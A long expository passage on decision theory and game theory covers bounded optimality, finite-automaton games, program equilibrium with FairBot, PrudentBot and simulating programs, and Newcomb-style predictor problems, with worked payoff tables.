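No sequence of these rules does better. The third rule alone scores only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it usually finishes too late. One simulation tested a mail sorter that had to read each zip code before the next letter arrived. At the ideal letter rate, the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% with no extra computing power.

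None of these programs has to calculate an expected utility. The best sequence can run its rules in order of quality, so the machine only has to act on the last answer it received. The designers' algorithm compared the sequences using the probabilities of different deadlines, but the finished program doesn't contain those probabilities. Russell and Subramanian say that the utility function defines the designer's problem and that the agent need not represent it. On their proposal, a program is rational because it ranks best among the programs compared, even though it doesn't make the comparison itself. It also need not behave as if it maximized expected utility, because the best program for a slow machine will often choose acts that a maximizer with the same observations would reject.

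Suppose the comparing program in the desert case uses $5 of battery power per trip and the single rule "pay" uses almost none. If the machine will only ever meet the driver described at the start, the single rule is better by about $5 per trip, so the comparing program isn't bounded-optimal.

Some researchers apply the same idea to people. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes *resource-rational analysis* as a recent development in cognitive science. In this approach, the agent's utility function accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes, so a mental shortcut that looks like a mistake may be a good use of limited resources.

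### The same program on a faster machine

A slightly faster chip could change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, modeled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare the speeds of algorithms. A program *l* is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀

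Here *n* measures how complex an environment is, *V*\* is a program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster or given *k* times the memory. The program needs only a machine that is better by a fixed factor to match any rival in all sufficiently complex environments.

They proved that algorithms that are optimal in the ordinary sense are a special case, and that a single program can meet the standard under many different kinds of time pressure. This program runs a series of other programs one after another, suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. With the three rules above, this means doing nothing, running the first rule twice and then running the third. On a machine four times as fast, the third rule's answer arrives after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine has only the 0.2 answer by then.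 To act at the right time, the program also needs either a signal that the deadline has come or a target quality at which it can stop.

This standard is more robust than strict bounded optimality, but it guarantees less about performance on any particular machine. A program could meet it with a *k* of a million and still be useless on the engineer's computer.

### Players who pay for complexity

*Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein 1998) describes a model in which each player chooses a machine to play an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for her, and prefers simple machines to complex ones. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, but in a repeated game players can punish defection in later rounds.

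Each machine is a *finite automaton*. It has states that each specify an act, and the other player's act determines which state comes next. In one version of the model, players care first about points and use the number of states only to break ties.

Even this slight preference for simplicity can change which machine a player chooses. The "grim" machine cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If both players use it and care enough about the future, neither can earn more points by switching. But because both always cooperate, neither machine ever enters its punishing state. Either player could remove that state and earn just as much with a simpler machine, which she would prefer. So the pair is not a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only her own.

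Cooperation survives if the machines use their punishments. Suppose each machine starts by defecting, switches to cooperating after the other has also defected, and goes back to defecting if the other defects again. Two such machines earn 1 point each in the first round and 3 in every later round. A player who defects in a later round gets 4 points and then 1, instead of 3 and 3. This leaves her worse off if she values a point in the next round more than half as much as a point now.

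These results depend heavily on what counts as complexity. Rubinstein cites work by Banks and Sundaram in which players also prefer machines with fewer transitions between states, as a final tie-breaker, and only constant defection remains.

In another of his examples, a machine can do well because it doesn't count rounds. Two players decide in each of 101 rounds whether to stop or continue. Each gets 3 points for every round in which both continue. If one stops, the game ends, and she gets 5 while the other gets 0. If both stop, each gets 1. Each player wants to stop just before the other, so the only equilibrium is to stop at once. Now suppose each player loses points for every state in her machine. A machine that never stops needs one state, and a machine that stops in round 101 needs 101. Stopping in the last round gains only 2 points, so if each state loses a player at least 0.02 points,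 both using machines that never stop is also an equilibrium.

Both models limit the machines but not how well the players reason when choosing them. The choice is harder than in the ordinary game, because a player has to consider complexity as well as points. Rubinstein doesn't find this strange, since people often think hard about what instructions to give someone with limited abilities. The engineer is in the same position. Rubinstein is less convinced that the difficulty of counting explains why real people continue, because he expects that they would also continue in short games with plenty of time to think.

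### An opponent for every program

Would unlimited time and memory make perfect rationality possible? Rubinstein considers a game in which each player is a program that reads the other's code and then chooses an action. He asks whether some program makes the best reply to every program it might face.

The obvious method is to calculate the other program's choice and then pick the best reply. If both programs try this, they may both run forever, so the model has to specify a default act for a player whose program gives no answer. If the two default acts are a Nash equilibrium, the always-rational program exists. It can calculate the other's choice whenever there is one, and otherwise both players take their default acts, which are best replies to each other.

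In other games, it doesn't exist. In one of Rubinstein's examples, both players' default act is *b*, and the first player's points are as follows:

| First player's act | Second player chooses *a* | Second player chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 2 |

The first player's best reply to *a* is *a*, and the best reply to *b* is *c*. For any program the first player might use, there is an opponent that calculates what that program will choose against it. The opponent plays *b* if the program will choose *a*, and *a* if it will choose *c*, so the program's choice is wrong either way. If the program never finishes, the first player plays *b*, which is never the best reply.

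The argument requires that the opponent can read the program's code, and that a rational player must reply well to *every* computable opponent. The opponent in the argument sometimes gives up points to defeat the program, earning 2 by answering *a* with *b* when it could earn 3 by answering with *a*. Rubinstein doubts that the result is a good reason to study bounded rationality, and thinks ordinary limits on time and size cause the more interesting difficulties.

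A similar problem arises without an opponent. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take a guaranteed ½ or choose an option that pays 1 if its program would take the ½, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice, and would always prefer whichever option it didn't choose, so no agent can follow standard decision theory here. Comparing programs avoids the contradiction, because those that take the ½ get ½ and those that choose the other option get 0. Likewise, given a finite machine and a probability for each opponent in Rubinstein's game, some program has the highest average score even if no program always replies well.

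### Best by luck

A program that bets everything on a lottery and wins isn't bounded-optimal, because a program's value is an average over everything that might have happened. But a program can still be bounded-optimal because of luck in how it came about. If a random generator happened to produce the best program for the mail sorter, that program would be exactly as rational under the definition as the same program written by the sorter's designers.

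The economist Herbert Simon distinguished *substantive* from *procedural* rationality. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes this as shifting attention from how good an outcome is to whether a feasible process could produce it. Bounded optimality draws on both, judging a program by its results but comparing it only with programs that the machine can run. Its defenders can accept that the random generator's program is rational and deny credit only to its author. Natural selection didn't reason about how to design human brains either, and we don't conclude that people can't be rational.

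Averaging over environments doesn't remove luck about mathematics, because mathematical facts are the same in every environment. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a choice between a guaranteed 0.6 and a gamble that pays the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Calculating that digit is probably infeasible, so taking the 0.6 seems rational. But if the digit is 1, the best program for this problem is a single line that takes the gamble, even though anyone who installed it would be guessing.

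A defender could have the designer also assign a probability of ½ to each value of the digit. The program that takes the 0.6 would then be best. This natural reply needs a different account of uncertainty, because ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can specify how best to use a given amount of computing on every problem. They instead judge a learner over an endless series of choices, so one lucky guess doesn't help it for long. For each choice, the learner estimates how much it will earn, and its estimates must not, on average, stay above its actual rewards. It also considers hypotheses, each of which specifies an act and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the total reward in those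 tests falls further and further short of the predictions. If such a learner is offered bets on one remote digit of π after another and can't predict the digits better than chance, it comes to value each bet at about ½. The standard applies only in the long run, however, so a learner could choose badly a million times and still meet it.

The π example also counts against Russell's stronger claim that for a bounded system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense". He argues that we can't ask what an agent should do when it can't calculate what it should do. But when we say that someone who can't calculate the digit should take the 0.6, we are judging an act.

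### Whose environments?

The single rule "pay" beat the comparing program by $5 because every driver was of the usual kind. Suppose instead that a few drivers rescue only machines they expect not to pay, and that the comparing program can detect which kind of driver it has met. Against one of these drivers, refusing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and paying is worth 0.01 × $999,000 = $9,990. The comparing program is worth its battery power if more than about one driver in 196,000 is of this kind. An engineer who has never heard of such drivers would install the single rule, but might well choose differently after meeting one.

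Russell and Subramanian's formula uses the designer's probabilities. That suits her task of choosing a program, but it makes the program's rationality depend on beliefs that the program may not contain. If she believed that drivers rescue machines that go in circles, a machine that went in circles would count as rational. We could require her beliefs to be reasonable, but we would then need a separate theory of rational belief. Using the actual frequencies of environments avoids this, but a program could then stop being rational because of an unnoticed change elsewhere.

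Simon's original proposal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, ties rational behavior to the kinds of environments in which an organism exists. This is a sensible guide for animals with a long history in one habitat, but it is less helpful for a new machine, because someone has to decide whether unusual drivers belong to its kind of environment. AIXI, an idealized agent, is at the other extreme. It evaluates policies over a class containing every computable environment, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains. That avoids relying on one designer's opinions, but the ideal ignores how much computation it would need. Even if we borrowed only its range of environments, we would be judging the desert machine partly by how it does in worlds without deserts.

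It seems best to accept that bounded optimality is relative to a machine, a set of environments with their probabilities, and a utility function. Engineers can work with that, since they usually know all three well enough. But the question of whether a program is rational has no answer until someone specifies all three.

### A boat before a flood

The AI theorist Cole Wyeth points out that the best thing to build may not be intelligent. It might be a boat if the world is about to flood, or nothing if we average over all possible universes.

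Russell and Subramanian's formula compares only programs for a fixed machine, so a boat can't be the best option. But the best program can be as passive as a boat. In their example with three rules, no rule finishes within a one-second deadline, so the best program is the empty one. If the engineer's machine floats when still and capsizes when it moves, its best program in a flood also does nothing.

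Russell and Subramanian could accept that the empty program is rational there. They count any physical thing as an agent if we wish to view it in terms of its perceptions and actions, and they deliberately don't require it to think. But if they accept this, "rational" means little more than "worth installing".

Another reply is to add a test of agency. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". On his definition, an agent must generate its courses of action while it runs, so a robot that follows a predefined path is not an agent. This differs from the determinism argument because Foster accepts that the model at the core of a modern AI agent is a fixed function.

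Bounded optimality could then be used to rank the programs, and a test like Foster's to identify which of them are agents. That deals with the boat and the empty program, but it means that the program most worth installing may not be a rational agent. If the single rule "pay" comes out ahead by $5 of battery power, the engineer should install it, even though only the comparing program could count as a rational agent.

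## Principals who choose programs that others can read

So far, the engineer has been the only one choosing a program, and the driver has been a fixed part of her surroundings. If he also sent a program in his place, the best code for each of them would depend on what the other submitted. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a game for this kind of situation:

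1. Each principal submits a program.
2. Each program receives the text of the others' code and returns an act.
3. The acts together determine each principal's payoff.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no principal can do better by changing only her own program. Tennenholtz requires every program to halt. He drew on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

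### Cooperating with a copy

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Both are better off if they both open it than if neither does, but each does best if only the other one opens it. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but unlike the version Rubinstein studied, it has only one round. With the usual payoffs, the first principal's points and then the second's are as follows:

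| First program's act | Second program cooperates | Second program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other side does, so if the principals chose acts directly, the only equilibrium would be for both to defect and get 1 each. But suppose they both submit this program:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

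The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each principal gets 3. If one principal submits any other program, the codes no longer match, so the other principal's program defects. She then gets 1 if her new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so she can't gain by changing. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, with 1 point each. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the identical-code program to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

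Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem about which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce. A principal's minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the other program can always defect and hers can defect back. The theorem is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of acts, possibly randomized, produces those payoffs and gives every principal at least her minimum. The proof uses a longer identical-code program, which plays an assigned part if all the codes match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted something different.

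This includes some very unequal arrangements. Suppose the first program always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time. The first principal gets an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. If the first principal submits different code, she will get at most 1. An arrangement like this is stable as long as the second program cooperates at least a third of the time. The theorem therefore does not determine which of many equilibria the principals will reach, or whether they will reach one at all.

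### Who is being rational?

If each principal expects the other to submit the identical-code program, submitting it too earns her more than any other program could. The program itself only compares two strings and contains no information about payoffs, so it does none of this reasoning. Daniel Filan, interviewing Oesterheld on the podcast AXRP (episode 49, 2026), remarks that programs like this don't compute expected utility. If the payoff for mutual defection rose to 10, the program would keep cooperating with its copy until a principal replaced it.

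The program's act isn't the best reply to the other program's act either. If the other program's cooperation were held fixed, defecting would earn 5 points instead of 3. But the principal can't get the 5, because she would have to change her program's code to make it defect, and the other program would then defect too. From the outside view, she is comparing 3 points with at most 1. The hitchhiker program was in a similar position in the city, where the engineer would have been $1,000 richer if it had kept the money.

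One might object that it makes no sense to hold the other program's act fixed, since two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs can't return different outputs. An older version of this argument concerns people. Howard compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. If each player knows that the other will reach the same decision, each should cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Binmore also considered players who can read each other's descriptions, but rejected cooperation in that game as irrational. Whether cooperating is rational for the program itself depends partly on who is right, but the identical-code program doesn't reason in either way.

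Requiring identical code is also brittle, because an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect, and so does a harmless rewording such as "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code, and he thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway. A principal could give her program a list of acceptable codes, but Barasz and colleagues object that all the relevant reasoning would then happen outside the program.

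### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other without end. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots might seem to have the same problem, since each one's act depends on what it can prove about the other's. But they cooperate, because of the same theorem of Löb's that made a program take $5 instead of $10:

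1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each FairBot can then prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates.
3. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. The axioms are enough to prove this from the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Real programs can't search through proofs of every length, but the result still holds if each program searches up to a large enough limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect. Searching through all possible proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long in practice, but Critch and colleagues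 point out that a program could try the right proof first.

If its axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A principal who faces FairBot can therefore get a payoff of at most 3. She gets 3 by submitting FairBot herself, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms.

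Barasz and colleagues take one weakness of FairBot seriously. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 5 at no risk. They compare such a program to a cold virus that could mutate and make you much sicker but doesn't, since nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus. Their second program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that the ordinary axioms are consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't rule out that a FairBot might "prove" a falsehood and cooperate with a defector.

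Oesterheld is less sure that a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. A principal who knows this literature might choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against the first could then do worse overall, because others on the list might check for exactly that and defect in return. He thinks exploitation makes more sense in a tournament, where many entries don't work as intended.

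### Simulating the other program

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld showed how one program can simulate another without an endless loop. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

If both principals submit this program, each simulation has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and a 95% chance of starting another. The chain contains 19 simulations on average, and it ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous act.

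A principal who replaces her program with one that always defects gets 5 points when the other program cooperates outright and 1 point the rest of the time:

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

This is well below 3, and defecting only some of the time also earns less than 3. A smaller probability of cooperating outright would make defection even less profitable, but the simulations would take longer.

Here is what a principal would get from each program against four opponents, assuming that the programs have enough time:

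| Her program | An exact copy | A reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-code program | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

Oesterheld later proved that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program also cooperate with one another, although PrudentBot needs a small change to allow for an opponent that sometimes cooperates with defectors. None of them cooperates with the identical-code program.

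### Does the extra reasoning make a program more rational?

FairBot's act depends on a conclusion about what the other program will do, and FairBot can respond sensibly to code its principal never thought of. Both make it a better candidate for a rational agent than the identical-code program. The simulating program has the same advantages, though it gets its information by running the other program instead of reasoning about it.

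But the higher payoff is not why either program cooperates, since neither contains the payoffs. We can see this by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code, which gives a program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". By the same argument from Löb's theorem, two CUPODs prove that they will both defect, and so they defect, although CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot. They reason exactly as well as two FairBots but earn 1 point each instead of 3.

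Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, giving a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their proof system, swapping cooperation and defection turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns each of these programs into the other, so the two must do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. The principal who submitted CUPOD, the more generous-looking program, gets nothing, and the other gets 5.

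In Drescher's terms, these programs are still situation-action machines, with a more sophisticated way to find out what situation they are in. Unlike Slepnev's proof-searching agent, they don't compare the utilities of their acts. PrudentBot's designers knew that 5 is more than 3 and added the second check, so PrudentBot behaves as though it knew this too.

Critch and colleagues describe another program, which looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. This at least relates the opponent's act to its own, though it ignores what would happen if it defected. In the *AXRP* interview, Filan suggests that the program first check whether its opponent would cooperate even if the program defected, and defect if so. This is closer to what we would expect of a rational agent, but it requires the program to reason about an act it may never perform, which raises difficulties of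 its own. Filan points out that simulation doesn't avoid them, because the opponent responds to code. To simulate its response to a defection, one would have to decide which defecting program's code to show it.

When Barasz and colleagues ask whether rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they answer "no, not yet", mainly because the perfectly reliable exchange of code is so artificial.

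### More than two players

With three players, Oesterheld's simulating program would have to simulate both of the others. Each simulation would start an average of 1.9 more (0.95 × 2), so their number could grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive.

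Each program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first one below some threshold, such as 0.05. If that number comes first on the list, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the same list. Every simulated program is then nearer to the same stopping point, so all the simulations end. The outputs form the history of an imaginary repeated game, and each program chooses its real action in response to that history. Many simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can finish in a reasonable time.

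If all the players' programs receive the same random list, they can achieve nearly everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues prove that any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than her minimum can arise in an equilibrium, even if the players must coordinate their random choices to get them. But the programs match a repeated game exactly only if the principals agree on the list and the threshold, which brings back some of the coordination that the identical-code program needed.

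With separate random lists, these programs achieve less. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two of them hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. Suppose the second and third pirates' programs hire lawyers whenever their simulations show the first pirate defecting. The first pirate's program could then use its own random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the other programs simulates it with different numbers, so each detects a defection with probability ¾, independently of the other and of what the first pirate's program really does. They both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Otherwise, the first pirate gets 14 if his program defects and 10 if it cooperates, an average of 13:

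9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

That is more than the 10 he would get by cooperating, and Cooper and colleagues show that no other punishment would bring him down to 10.

Roughly, these programs can sustain an arrangement without a shared list if no player would gain by deviating with some probability *q* when each of the others independently punishes her with probability *q*. They can achieve almost all of Tennenholtz's payoffs in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. More elaborate simulation-based programs can do somewhat better in other games, but Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness they can't achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. No one has yet determined exactly which equilibria they can achieve.

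### Code that others can only partly read

All of these programs need to read or run the other side's code. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only the probabilities of facing each possible program. They assume each principal can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes any action she likes. Leaving aside equilibria in which principals choose their programs at random, they prove that the only possible outcomes are then those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both programs defect.

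For example, if one program sees only how the other behaves in a set of tests, the other's principal can submit a program that cooperates in the tests and defects in the game. The engineer would have had a similar incentive if her driver had been unable to read the machine's code. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving programs more information about each other allowed an equilibrium to sustain more cooperation.

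Other recent work uses language models, which can interpret code without proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests them in program games with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to interpret other players' programs approximately, as a practical substitute for the exact analysis that FairBot needs.

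### Two sensible choices and no meeting

Good choices by the principals don't guarantee a good result, even when everyone can read everyone's code. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) describe two principals whose AI assistants have to agree on one of three slots for a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

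| Slot both assistants choose | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first principal thinks there is a 50% chance that the second will submit a program that picks slot 2 unless it reads the code "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. Otherwise, she expects "always slot 2". If she submits "always slot 1", her expected payoff is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Any other program would face slot 2 in both cases and earn at most 1. So "always slot 1" is her best choice, as it would be for any probability above one third.

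The second principal reasons in the same way and submits "always slot 2". The assistants choose different slots, and both principals get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a *subjective equilibrium*, because each principal's program is the best one by her own beliefs. It isn't a program equilibrium, since either principal could have got 1 by accepting the other's slot. If they made a mistake, it was about each other's programs. The ability to read code didn't help, because neither program's choice depended on the other's code.

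DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can *renegotiate*. Each program has a default, such as "always slot 1", and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. If the other program can also renegotiate, each computes the outcome their defaults would produce. If both rules then give the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Here they could both replace a failed meeting with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

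DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal can always choose some program that renegotiates without expecting to lose by it, provided she is certain that the other program won't treat hers worse for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, she never expects to lose by being willing to accept her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each principal, which is what slot 3 gives them. The programs still have to recognize each other as willing to renegotiate, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that they can do this by checking whether the other's code follows an agreed template.

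## When the best plan and the best act come apart

Most programs never encounter the conflict between the best plan and the best act found in the desert case and in games between copies. An engineer usually gets the best results by writing code that chooses whatever looks best given what it has observed. Understanding why this usually works also lets us identify when it doesn't.

### Why the two views usually agree

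Suppose the engineer's machine has to choose between two roads. The short road is worth $100 if it is dry and nothing if it has flooded, and the long road is worth $60 in any weather. There is a 20% chance of a flood. A radio station broadcasts a warning on 90% of flooded days and, by mistake, on 10% of dry ones. A policy has to say which road to take after a warning and which to take otherwise. Each choice adds the following to the policy's expected value:

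| Observation | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| Warning (26% of days) | 0.08 × $100 = $8.00 | 0.26 × $60 = $15.60 |
| No warning (74% of days) | 0.72 × $100 = $72.00 | 0.74 × $60 = $44.40 |

The value of a policy is the sum of one number from each row, so the engineer can pick the larger number in each row separately. Her best policy is to take the long road after a warning and the short road otherwise, which is worth $87.60.

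A machine that has just received a warning assigns a probability of 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, to the road being dry, so the short road is worth about $31 and the long road $60. These are the numbers in the top row divided by 0.26. Dividing both by the same amount can't change which is larger, so the machine chooses the road that the engineer would have chosen for it.

In general, the expected value of a policy π is

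*V*(π) = Σₒ Σₛ *P*(*s*, *o*) × *U*(*s*, π(*o*))

Here *o* is an observation, π(*o*) is the policy's act after *o*, and *s* is the state of the world, including anything a predictor has already done. If the probabilities *P*(*s*, *o*) are the same for every policy, the act chosen for an observation affects only that observation's terms in the sum. Those terms add up to the probability of the observation times the expected utility of the act given the observation. The best policy therefore performs the best act after every observation with nonzero probability.

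A machine that acts several times affects what it will observe later, since it reaches some forks only by taking certain roads. The best plan and the best act still agree if the machine remembers everything it has seen and done. All the possibilities it considers at a later fork then include the same earlier acts, so the probability of those acts multiplies all of them equally and cancels, as 0.26 did. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the general result that, for an agent with perfect recall, a plan is optimal at the outset if and only if it is *time consistent*, meaning that the agent never reaches a point where switching to another plan for the rest of the problem would have a higher expected payoff.

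### A predictor changes what the program will see

The case of the driver in the desert fails the condition on probabilities. The probability that a machine observes it has reached the city is 0.99 if its code pays and 0.01 if its code refuses. The engineer multiplies the value of each act by its own probability, and paying ranks far higher. The machine in the city leaves both probabilities out, as it did with the 0.26. But here the two probabilities differ, and leaving them out reverses the ranking.

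The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the large box holds the million before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. The best policy depends on what the predictor forecasts, because a program might do one thing when the large box is full and another when it is empty. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the program would do on seeing a full box, is right 99% of the time, and fills the box only if it predicts that the program would leave the $1,000.

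| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy and the best act differ only when the large box is full, because what the program would do on seeing it empty doesn't affect the prediction. If the predictor instead considered what the program would do on seeing an empty box, the policy and the act would differ only when the box is empty. The best policy would then take both boxes when the large one is full and leave the $1,000 when it is empty, for an expected $990,990. A program with this policy would get nothing if it found the large box empty.

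Schwarz thinks an agent who can see whether the million is there should take both boxes either way. He points out that whether one-boxers do better depends on which agents we compare. Among agents who saw a full box, those who took both are $1,000 richer, and the same is true among agents who saw an empty one. Among all agents, those who took both are far poorer, because most of them saw an empty box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants her agent to do well over its lifetime should take this into account, but he doesn't think it makes leaving the $1,000 rational for an agent who can see what is in the boxes.

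*Counterfactual mugging*, a case devised by Vladimir Nesov, is harder to accept because the agent's policy doesn't even affect how often it faces the choice. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he forecasts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Suppose that his forecasts are right 99% of the time. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

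Pay after tails: 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900

Refuse after tails: 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50

An engineer would install code that pays whenever the predictor is more than 50.5% accurate. But the request reveals that the coin landed tails, so the machine will never get the $10,000 and paying just loses $100. This conflict arises because the policy for tails changes what the predictor does after heads, so the engineer can no longer fill in the two rows of her table separately. The probability of the observation doesn't cause it, since the machine receives the request half the time whatever its policy is. The machine should refuse according to CDT and EDT, but pay according to UDT.

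### What an evidential agent does over time

EDT doesn't always follow the best plan when a predictor is involved, even though it leaves the $1,000 in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The hitchhiker case already shows this, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain more about why in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which extends both theories to agents that act, observe the result and act again.

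An evidential agent that will act many times could treat either its next act alone or everything it plans to do from now on as evidence about the world. Everitt and colleagues call these two approaches *action-evidential* and *policy-evidential* decision theory. CDT has only one natural extension to repeated decisions, because intervening on a future act provides no evidence about anything earlier.

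In one example, a parasite makes people sick and also makes them like petting cats. An agent that may later meet a kitten can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent notices that it would leave the kitten alone, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't use that evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

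Suppose that half of all people have the parasite and that 80% of people meet a kitten. When they meet one, people with the parasite pet it 80% of the time and others 20%. The probability of never petting a kitten is then 0.36 for someone with the parasite and 0.84 for someone without it. An agent that has neither met a kitten nor seen a doctor would lower its probability of having the parasite from 50% to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.84) = 30% just by planning never to pet one.

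A policy-evidential agent considers whole policies. Unlike the engineer, it takes everything it has observed as given, and at each step it has to expect that it will later do what seems best at the time. This rules out some silly plans. For example, the agent can't make rain less likely by resolving to do something very out of character if it rains. Once it was raining, the agent would have no reason to follow through.

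The same requirement prevents some profitable plans. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Either kind of evidential agent would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw, so both choose not to look, even though looking is free. A causal agent has no reason to avoid looking, because it will take both boxes anyway.

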